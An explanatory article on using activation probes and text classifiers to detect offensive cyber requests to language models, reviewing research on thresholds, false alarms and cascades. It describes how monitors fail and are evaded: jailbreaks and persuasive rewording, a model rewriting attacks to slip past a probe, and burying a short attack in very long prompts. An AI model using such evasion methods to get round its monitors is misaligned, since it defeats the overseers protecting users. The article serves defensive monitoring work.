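# Detecting offensive cyber intent from a language model's internal activations

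## What a probe reads, and what "intent" can mean

Large language models such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can explain how a piece of malware works, find flaws in source code and write programs that exploit those flaws. Both people who defend computer systems and people who break into them want this help. The companies that run the models therefore try to detect *offensive cyber intent*, a user's aim to attack computer systems without authorization. One way is *prompt screening*, in which a separate program, usually another language model, judges the text of each request. More recently, developers have added *probes*, small classifiers whose input is the numbers the model computes internally while processing the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for cyberattack requests, and its findings informed the safeguards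 on Google's public Gemini products.

A probe takes very little compute to run, but it is unclear what its output shows about the user, because of where the activations it reads come from and how developers train the probe.

### From prompt to activations

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It first swaps each token of the prompt for a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from tokens that came earlier in the text. The other part, a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms what has built up at that position so far. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step as

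$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

where $h_t^l$ is the list for token $t$ after layer $l$. These lists are the model's *activations*. There are a lot of them. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, which comes to about 131,000 numbers for each token if one counts a single list per layer. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, Gemini and Claude share this basic design, though OpenAI has not published the architecture of its recent models.

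After the last layer, the model converts the list of activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step formally. The software picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes activations for the new token, and the process repeats to produce the rest of the answer.

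Each position in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the request "Scan this network for open ports. The owner has given me written permission," the activations at "Scan" are therefore the same whatever follows. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, so it is the natural place for a monitor to read activations before the answer starts.

### When a monitor can look

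The earliest opportunity is the prompt text itself, which a screening model can judge before the main model has done anything.

A probe can score the main model's activations once the model has processed the prompt, before it writes the first word of the answer. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) uses the activations at the last token of the user's turn. The exact position matters. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's last word and the answer, and Zhao and colleagues compared the activations on either side of them in three open models. At the user's last word, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Without the formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions dropped from 96% to 58.9%. A probe placed a few tokens too late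 may therefore detect the model's coming refusal instead of the harmfulness of the request.

A probe can also score each token as the model writes, so that the developer can cut an answer off partway. Training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe must compute each score without seeing the rest of the conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the score over 16 tokens during training in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic system that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole answer flagged. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes false alarms in professional conversations to probes that rely on isolated keywords and technical terms.

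The finished answer is the last thing a check can read. An *exchange classifier* judges the request and the answer together; the version that Cunningham and colleagues built starts with the prompt alone and judges again as the answer grows. The purpose of some requests becomes clear only when the model begins to respond, and an answer that looks innocent alone may look different next to its question. A check that waits for the complete answer has the most information, but it comes too late to withhold the answer if the user has been seeing it as it was generated.

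### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's activation list by a learned weight and adds up the results. It averages these token scores over the prompt, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation list of token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The probe flags the request if $p$ exceeds a chosen *threshold*. Kramár and colleagues take $x_j$ from one layer in the middle of the model, while Cunningham and colleagues join the lists from all layers end to end.

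Suppose a model has three numbers per token. Let $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, and let the prompt have two tokens with activations $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0.2, 0.8)$.

- The score of token one is $2(0.2) - 1(0.4) + 0.5(0) = 0$.
- The score of token two is $2(1.5) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.8) = 3.2$.
- The mean is 1.6, and adding $b$ gives 0.6.
- The output is $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$, which a threshold of 0.5 flags.

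Averaging can also hide a suspicious token. If eight bland tokens that score 0 are added, the mean falls to 0.32 and the output to about 0.34, so the flag disappears even though the suspicious token is still there. Using the highest token score instead of the mean would restore the flag, but a single stray word could then trigger a flag in a long harmless document. Much of the engineering in this field goes into finding better compromises between these two rules.

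The weights come from labelled examples. A developer collects prompts, marks each as harmful (1) or harmless (0), runs them through the model and saves the activations. Training then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example with label $y$ is

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the two-token prompt is labelled "harmful", its loss is $-\ln 0.65 \approx 0.44$. If it is labelled "harmless", the loss is about 1.04, and training pushes the probe's weights harder and in the opposite direction. Training does not change the language model. It also doesn't need much data. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough.

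Probes add little computation because the main model already computes the activations in order to answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe across all layers of a mid-sized open model adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so needed to run a small separate classifier. The linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 learned numbers, and in preliminary tests it did better than language-model monitors with an estimated 8 billion. However, only whoever runs the model can use a probe. A business that rents a closed model over the internet can screen prompts and answers but can't access the activations.

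### The threshold and its two errors

Changing the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that the probe flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful requests that it misses. In the example above, if the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.7, the probe no longer flags the prompt, which avoids a false positive if the prompt was harmless but causes a false negative if it was an attack.

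*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how well probes typically perform. It trained them to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, a broader target than cyberattacks. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

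Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag mostly harmless requests. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with the probe's rates would flag 43 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 230 would be right. That is far too inaccurate to justify refusing every flagged request, but the same detector is useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely, and McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes for that role.

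### Four things a flag might mean

When the probe flags a request about a flaw in a web server, the flag is compatible with at least four different facts, only one of which is about intent. People in the field would still commonly say that the probe has detected harmful intent.

A probe can score well on a benchmark by recognizing phrasing and subject matter, such as hacking. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on public collections of harmful and everyday requests. They then replaced the dangerous content with something innocent but kept the sentence pattern, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless requests as malicious. Rephrasing the same harmless content removed most of the errors. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary,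 such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The training data made such errors likely, because its blunt criminal requests and ordinary instructions differed in so many superficial ways that counting words separated them nearly as well as the probes did.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran a stricter comparison, using pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic. A probe on a Llama model, with its threshold set on ordinary benchmark data, flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests in the main set. But probes trained on matched pairs could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones in the three models where Schwarz tried this. The activations therefore contain information beyond the topic, and whether a probe uses that information depends on its training examples.

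*The answer would help an attack.* This depends on the content, whoever asks for it. Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange by whether it contains harmful material that the model should have refused. If a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, asks for a working attack program, such a classifier may correctly flag the exchange. Answers also vary in how much they help. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark with 430 tasks from vulnerable software, splits each task into an analysis of the flaw, a "proof of concept" that shows the flaw can be triggered, and an exploit. Public code collections use the last two terms inconsistently, so even careful labellers will disagree about where to draw the line between them.

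*The model treats the request as harmful.* Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and added the difference to the activations of new, harmless requests. The models then answered a follow-up question as if those requests could cause harm. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the response. But the classification is the model's own, learned in training, and can be wrong. It also shifts with style. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that text classifiers and probes both flag fewer requests as the wording becomes less blunt, even when the aim stays the same.

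*The user means harm.* Only this sense of "intent" is offensive cyber intent, and better training cannot remove the limit on a probe's ability to detect it. The model computes its activations from the text it is given. If an attacker and an authorized tester send the same text after the same conversation, the activations are identical and so is the probe's score. The port-scanning request therefore gets the same score whether the written permission it mentions is real or invented. Schwarz makes the correct verdict depend on the text, the intent, and a context that includes authorization, role and target, and notes that a probe has no verified information about the intent or the context. A probe can detect what the text implies with less compute or more clearly than a second model would, but it cannot add facts about the user that the text lacks.

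Text is still evidence of intent, because people sometimes state bad aims and a long conversation reveals more than a single line does. But published work tends to use "intent" to mean the stated aim. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays fixed while the framing changes from benign through ambiguous to malicious. This is a good test of whether a model responds to a stated purpose, but a criminal can type the benign version.

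Training labels have the same gap. David and colleagues call their target "binary user intent", and their examples contrast ordinary requests with attacks, unsafe requests and scams, all taken from 29 public datasets. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the labels. At Google, security experts labelled the prompts, and one of their examples of an attack is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", a question about a standard way of breaking into databases that any student on a security course might ask. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a grader that assigns intent from the prompt alone, and describes such judgments as "relatively subjective". Recording intent itself would require finding out who sent each request and what they did with the answer, and none of these datasets contains that information.

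### Two senses of "dual-use"

Security knowledge is dual-use. A description of how an intruder gets past a login page helps both the person repairing the page and the person attacking it. A *dual-use request* is one whose answer serves both purposes. A detector that has only the text of such requests will make errors about intent, even if it classifies the text perfectly.

The detector is also dual-use, but for a different reason. Its training labels determine what the weights respond to, and nothing in the formula for $p$ is specific to cyberattacks, so the same code trained with other labels would detect something else. McKenzie and colleagues tested their detector on medical notes and conversations about mental health, and as few as 32 examples from a new setting noticeably improved its performance. Their purpose was protective, but an owner with another purpose could use the same technique.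 Checking a user's credentials may help with ambiguous requests, but it doesn't limit what the detector's owner looks for.

### Three methods side by side

None of the methods in the table below has access to a user's actual purpose or authorization unless someone verifies them separately. The last column lists what else each method misses.

| Method | Input | Cost | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
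| Prompt screening | The text of the request | A second language model for each request; Kramár and colleagues warn that one as capable as the first could double the bill | Harm that emerges only in the answer; indirect wording |
| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | Repeated checks as the answer grows; about 50% more than the older pair of separate classifiers in the test by Cunningham and colleagues | An attack split across separate conversations |
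| Probe | The model's activations, for the prompt or during the answer | Close to zero for whoever runs the model | Indirect wording; a short harmful passage in a long prompt, if the probe averages |

Because the methods differ so much in cost, developers have good reason to combine them. In a *cascade*, the probe scores all the traffic and passes only a small share to a slower, more expensive language model. Google tested a cascade for Gemini, and Anthropic built one for Claude.

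## Laboratory tests: can harmful intent be read before the model answers?

A probe that scores a request before the answer begins can work only if the model's activations already differ between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers have found this difference in open models, whose activations anyone can record. They disagree mostly about whether a probe trained on one set of requests detects harmfulness or something that merely accompanied it in that set, which is harder to establish.

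### Predicting a harmful answer

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task, can weaken the model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) looked for a warning signal that developers could use during fine-tuning. They recorded activations from five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) at the last token of each input, before any output. They then trained a logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier, on these activations. The probe separated harmful from benign inputs with an AUROC above 0.9, both on data like the training set and on held-out data.

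AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank requests, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that a live service needs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives the example of a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 30% of harmful prompts, a measure called *recall*.

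Goel and colleagues say their probe detects "harmful intent", but they define its output as the probability that the input will elicit a harmful response. That probability depends on the input and the model, not on the user's purpose. So a criminal's request counts as negative if the model would refuse it, and a student's innocent question counts as positive if it would draw a dangerous answer. The same request for a port scanner could also get different labels for two models with different safety training. This makes the probe's target sensible for preserving safety during fine-tuning but wrong for judging users.

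Probes on early layers did about as well as probes on the final layers, at roughly 0.9. The paper interprets this as evidence that information about harm is available early in the computation. But the early probes may instead be responding to vocabulary, because early layers have done little to combine words into a meaning.

The fine-tuning results are also inconclusive. The new method uses a risk score, from either the probe or a language-model judge, to raise the penalty for departing from the original model. After training on 300 harmful examples, the five models complied with about 97% of harmful prompts under ordinary fine-tuning and 2 to 9% under the new method. But an existing method with fixed constraints already reduced compliance to between 4 and 14%, so most of the protection doesn't depend on the risk score's accuracy.

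*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a broader test, on 12 models from four families. It treats harmful intent as a *direction*, a list of weights along which the activations of harmful prompts extend further than those of harmless prompts. Such a direction separated the prompts on three held-out benchmarks, even in "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. However, the direction depended on how the researchers extracted it. Within one layer, the direction fitted at the last token was nearly at right angles to the one fitted on the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first from the activations left the second almost intact. Evidently, several directions can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and finding one does not show that the model uses it.

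### A model can register harm and still comply

The abliterated models are relevant to the worry that a probe might detect only that the model is about to refuse. Such a probe would be nearly useless, because it would flag requests the model turns down anyway and miss the harmful ones it answers. Zhao and colleagues, whose comparison of token positions appeared in the previous section, tested this on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

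Researchers tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. For each layer, they computed the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then measured which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the user's last word, the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average in all three models. At the last formatting token before the answer, the same requests were closer to the harmless average. The activations at the user's last word therefore still marked many of these requests as harmful, even though the model went on to comply.

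Interventions support the same conclusion. On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. When the model was asked the follow-up question mentioned earlier, whether the request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction reversed its answer, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". One would expect this if the refusal direction produces the wording of a refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

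This matters most for *jailbreaks*, rewordings designed to make a model accept a request it would otherwise refuse. Zhao and colleagues tried three kinds. Adding strings of optimized nonsense to the request or wrapping it in an elaborate template mainly weakened the refusal signal and often left the harmfulness signal in place. But persuasive rewording moved the harmfulness signal itself to the harmless side in some cases.

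The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to turn the signal into a detector, Latent Guard. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to screen text. On persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded, Latent Guard caught 42% on Llama 2, 65% on Llama 3 and 75% on Qwen 2, compared with 0%, 7% and 18% for Llama Guard 3. On plainly worded harmful requests that the models had accepted, Latent Guard caught more on Llama 2 (94% against 46%) and Llama 3 (59% against 37%), but slightly fewer on Qwen 2 (55% against 59%). Llama Guard 3 was also far better at catching template jailbreaks on Qwen 2.

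The results for harmful requests that the model accepted matter more than the averages, because the detector is supposed to catch what the model fails to refuse. On Llama 3 and Qwen 2, over 40% of these requests had activations closer to the harmless group, so the detector misses them too. A probe helps when a model represents a request as harmful but complies anyway. A model can also comply because it did not represent the request as harmful in the first place.

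Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. For providers who let customers fine-tune their models, a probe might therefore still work after an attack that removes a model's refusals, at least if the attack is as narrow as this one.

### The trigger-word objection

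Wang and colleagues dispute that such probes detect harmfulness at all. They argue that probes learn trigger words and "instructional patterns" (the way a request is phrased), and that the near-perfect scores in the literature come from testing on data too similar to the training data. They trained support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier, on the last token's activations in the last layer. They used models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

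Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but fell sharply on unfamiliar collections. One probe was trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations, using harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca. It detected only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, another standard collection.

A result this far below guessing suggests that the probe had learned a rule that was reversed on AdvBench. It may have learned that questions are harmful, because the harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones, from Alpaca, were largely instructions. Such a probe would label AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. A shift in scores could also explain the result. AdvBench has no harmless prompts, so accuracy on it is recall at one fixed threshold. If the scores of the whole dataset shifted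 down far enough, recall would fall to near zero even if harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones.

The word counter reached 84 to 100% accuracy within the familiar collections, which shows that vocabulary is enough to tell these collections apart. This doesn't show that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

The bread-for-bomb experiment is much better because it changes one thing at a time. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of the cleaned prompts correctly in their original phrasing, but 83 to 100% after rephrasing. The content was innocent both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the errors. However, GPT-4o did the cleaning and was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, with "launder money" changed to "lauder clothes" as an example. Some test sentences were therefore probably odd in ways that real requests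 are not.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", but their controls don't support so broad a claim. They varied the layer, the type of classifier and the model, and the probes failed each time, but the harmless training data never included requests phrased like the harmful ones. A probe could therefore separate the two classes by phrasing alone. The probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs did learn to tell harmful requests from similarly phrased harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also found that smaller models from the three families, when asked outright whether a prompt was harmful, answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of the prompts. This limits their claim, because the models can evidently make the distinction that the probes failed to extract.

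### How much survives on unfamiliar data

Two later studies trained on many datasets instead of one. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and trained a probe repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to training and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out. The drop was similar for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and about twice as large for two small Qwen models.

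Fomin's results support part of the objection. A simple classifier using only the activations identified a prompt's source dataset 89% of the time. Many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. But when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like such shortcuts, AUROC fell by only 0.1 percentage points, and he declines to say that shortcuts cause the gap between probes' performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. None of seven standard remedies closed that gap. Trigger words have not been shown to be the whole explanation for it.

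The table below shows results from three studies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of harmful prompts detected in a dataset not used for training. The rows use different thresholds, so small differences between them mean little.

| Study | Harmful prompts in training | Threshold | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ForbiddenQuestions only | Classifier's default | 15% | 8% |
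| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval only | Classifier's default | 42% | 29% |
| Fomin | All other collections | Score of 0.5 | 91% | 43% |
| *Prompted to Discriminate*, plain probe | All other collections | 1% of harmless prompts flagged | 78% | 24% |
| *Prompted to Discriminate*, with added instruction | All other collections | 1% of harmless prompts flagged | 94% | 45% |

More varied training data largely fix the failure on AdvBench, but HarmBench remains difficult. Reading the activations at the last formatting token instead of the user's last word raised Fomin's figure for HarmBench from 43 to 65%, but lowered recall on a collection of malicious emails from 71 to 29%. If Zhao and colleagues are right about what the later position reflects, the gain on HarmBench may come partly from detecting that the model is about to refuse.

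The last two rows come from *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), which exploits the gap between what a model can answer and what a probe can extract. The software appends a short instruction to the user's request, telling the model to classify the input. The probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and the software then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the user's answer. This takes far less compute than having a second model read the request.

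The instruction raised recall at a 1% false positive rate from 31 to 51% on a Llama model and from 18 to 42% on a Gemma model, but only from 30 to 35% on a Qwen model. These figures are averages over nine collections, each left out of training in turn. An instruction to sort inputs into meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the ranking of prompts about as much as one that named "malicious" and "benign". Naming the real classes helped more than "A" and "B" only at the strict threshold, where results are noisy. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

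Their AUROC figures help interpret the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. Even without the added instruction, AUROC on the unfamiliar collections ranged from 80 to 99%, while recall at the strict threshold was as low as 2% on one of them. With varied training data, the ranking of prompts mostly holds on new collections, but the threshold often needs to be reset. To choose a new threshold, an operator needs examples from the service's own traffic.

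Fomin also compared the probe with prompt screening by Llama Guard, at thresholds where each flagged 3 to 4% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe 65%, but the probe caught more jailbreaks, 60% compared with 29%. Neither is a substitute for the other, and a developer who replaced text screening with a probe of this kind would miss many plainly harmful requests that screening catches.

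### Requiring evidence from more than one place

More varied training data may not be enough to prevent false alarms where experts and attackers share a vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, an April 2026 study by academic and Anthropic researchers, reports that probes kept raising false alarms on professional biology conversations even when their training data included plenty of harmless material from the field. It attributes this partly to how earlier probes combine token scores, which gives a few alarming terms most of the weight.

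The new probe keeps the averaging over 16 tokens that Cunningham and colleagues introduced. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, the window score is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

During training, the score of the whole exchange is the average of its $K$ highest window scores, with $K = 8$ in the main experiments:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar z_t$$

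where $T_K$ is the set of positions with those scores. Suppose that the windows in one text score 6, 0, 0 and 0, and those in another score 3, 3, 3 and 0. A rule that takes the maximum ranks the first text as more suspicious. Averaging the top three gives 2 for the first and 3 for the second, which reverses the order.

The rule is less strict in practice than this example suggests, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and a single alarming word can raise all eight of the windows that count. A second change deals with such spikes more directly by adding a penalty to the loss for harmless training examples. The penalty is on the variance of the window scores, with more weight on the higher-scoring windows, and it pushes the probe to keep its scores steady when a sensitive term appears. The researchers left harmful examples out of this penalty because an attacker's request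 and its later elaboration may lie far apart, and including them made detection worse.

The tests covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe improved recall by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. It also raised AUROC from 97.4%, closing 31.2% of the gap to 100%. The data come mainly from biology, chemistry and general high-stakes conversations, not from cybersecurity.

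The gains also varied with the material. On a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates, the new probe beat the one by Cunningham and colleagues by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points in chemistry. On the high-stakes conversations it gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points and sometimes trailed other designs. The paper suggests this may be because these conversations had looser labels and averaged about 300 tokens, against 3,000 for the others. A short request gives a probe little text from which to accumulate evidence. The training labels also cover whole exchanges, including the answers, so the results are better evidence of how well a probe can monitor an answer in progress than of how well it can detect harmful intent beforehand.

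The high-stakes conversations came from McKenzie and colleagues, who had addressed the keyword problem in their training data. They had GPT-4o write thousands of messages in varied tones and styles, then removed those that a word-counting classifier could label from vocabulary alone. The resulting probes, on layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, also worked well on six outside datasets. Probes that used every token did best, and the one that used only the last token did consistently poorly. Wang and colleagues probed only the last token and trained on public collections without such filtering, so their results probably understate what a more careful design can do.

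Ordinary typing errors that leave the meaning of a request intact can also lower probe accuracy, as David and colleagues found.

### What carries over to cyber requests

A plainly worded request for ransomware resembles the prompts these experiments tested, and there is good reason to expect that a model's activations would show it is harmful before the answer begins. Most cyber requests are harder to classify, and the test datasets represent both the harmful and the benign ones poorly.

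In the harmful collections, "malicious" often means something other than a request for a cyberattack. Of the nine that David and Fomin used, two contain jailbreaks and three contain *prompt injections* (instructions that try to override the ones the model is supposed to follow), both of which are attacks on the language model itself. Someone who wants to break into a hospital network may ask an ordinary technical question that uses neither, and a probe's recall on jailbreaks does not predict whether it would flag that question.

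The harmless examples are the more serious problem. David and Fomin measured false positives against general chat and everyday instructions, which contain few requests from people who test or repair computer systems professionally. A threshold that flags 1% of such chat may flag most of a security team's work, much as the threshold Schwarz took from ordinary benchmark data flagged nearly every legitimate request. Training labels can add to these false positives. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes training examples include a message from someone worried that an exploit might disrupt the network beyond a conference. The message is correctly labeled high-stakes, even though its writer is being careful.

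*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) provides a set of 150 cybersecurity requests better suited to the question: 50 with a clear legitimate purpose, 50 that are dual-use or leave authorization unclear, and 50 that seek potentially harmful operational capabilities. It evaluates the responses of eight models, distinguishing full answers, partial answers and refusals. Running probes on the same requests would show whether their scores depend on a request's risk or only on its subject, and how they score the 50 ambiguous requests. However, a single false alarm among the 50 legitimate requests would be a 2% false-alarm rate, so the set is too small to confirm the 1% rate at which most of these studies report their results.

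## Google's probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

Public test sets contain few harmless requests from people who work in security. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Their data included attack requests, and legitimate requests that resemble them, that security experts had collected and labelled.

The probes score the prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the answer. The main alternative in the paper is to have Flash itself screen the prompt, so both methods use the same model on the same text.

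### Attacks and their lookalikes

The team tested the probes on nine datasets, five of attacks and four of harmless prompts. The simplest attacks are short requests such as the question about SQL injection quoted earlier. Their harmless counterparts are *hard negatives*, security requests that look like attacks. One asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Others ask the model to review code for vulnerabilities, or come from learners on security training platforms.

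In these examples, the experts separated requests to carry out an attack from requests to understand or prevent one, whoever sent them.

Two datasets contain synthetic conversations of several turns. In the attack version, they start out harmless or ambiguous and become openly malicious. In the hard-negative version, they cover similar topics but never become malicious. Two more datasets contain very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with entire codebases. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, which is several thousand pages of text. In the attack version, the harmful request may come at the start, at the end or just before the last codebase.

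The two remaining attack datasets test deliberate evasion. One applies known jailbreaks to the short attack requests. For the other, called adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests to get them past the monitor. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, in which case the monitor should let it through. A language model therefore compared Gemini's answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original. The attack counted as successful only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful.

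The largest harmless dataset contains 33,132 short prompts unrelated to security. The team calls flagging such prompts *overtriggering*. To make the test harder, they set the probe's threshold on non-coding prompts and tested it only on coding prompts.

The training set is small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It also included hard negatives, according to the paper's overview, but the breakdown by size doesn't list them separately. The probes were trained without long prompts, jailbreaks or rewritten attacks, with one exception described below.

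### Putting a price on each error

A single threshold has to serve all these purposes, so Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one score. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on hard negatives. Their published scores match a calculation that first averages the error rates within each of these three groups:

$$E = \frac{50\,\bar e_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,\bar e_{\text{missed}} + 2\,\bar e_{\text{hard}}}{57}$$

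Flash, for example, wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of ordinary prompts, missed 11.5% of attacks and flagged 16.9% of hard negatives. Weighting these rates by 50, 5 and 2 gives (25 + 57.5 + 33.8) / 57, or 2.04%.

The weights apply to rates, so the tradeoff in individual requests depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Raising the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points would flag about 1,000 more ordinary requests, while raising the miss rate by one percentage point would miss one more attack. Google's formula treats these two changes as equally bad, so at this base rate one missed attack carries the same penalty as about 1,000 interrupted users.

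The weight of 2 for hard negatives affects the final score but not the threshold, because the data used to set the threshold include only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The threshold is therefore chosen without considering how often the probe flags defenders. The team considers occasional false alarms on hard negatives acceptable, but defenders bear the consequences.

### How a long prompt hides a short attack

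The averaging problem from the earlier two-token example gets much worse as a prompt grows. Take the same probe, with its constant of −1, and a prompt of 100 tokens. One token scores 3.2 and the other 99 score 0. The mean is 0.032, and the output is

$$\sigma(0.032 - 1) \approx 0.28$$

A prompt with no suspicious token at all would score 0.27, so the attack has almost disappeared. If the probe takes the highest token score instead of the mean, the output is

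$$\sigma(3.2 - 1) \approx 0.90$$

and it stays at 0.90 however many bland tokens surround the suspicious one.

The results for Gemini closely match this arithmetic. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

Taking the maximum causes the opposite problem, because a long prompt gives a probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. For a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, the chance is $1 - e^{-0.9}$, or about 59%. One of Google's probes that relied on maxima caught all the long attacks, but it also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

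An earlier design by Anthropic researchers lies between the two. It keeps a running average of the linear probe's token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it, and uses the highest value the average reaches. In the example, the suspicious token raises the average to 1.6, which gives an output of 0.65 at any prompt length. On Google's data, this probe missed only 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It would therefore be of little use to a service with many users who discuss security.

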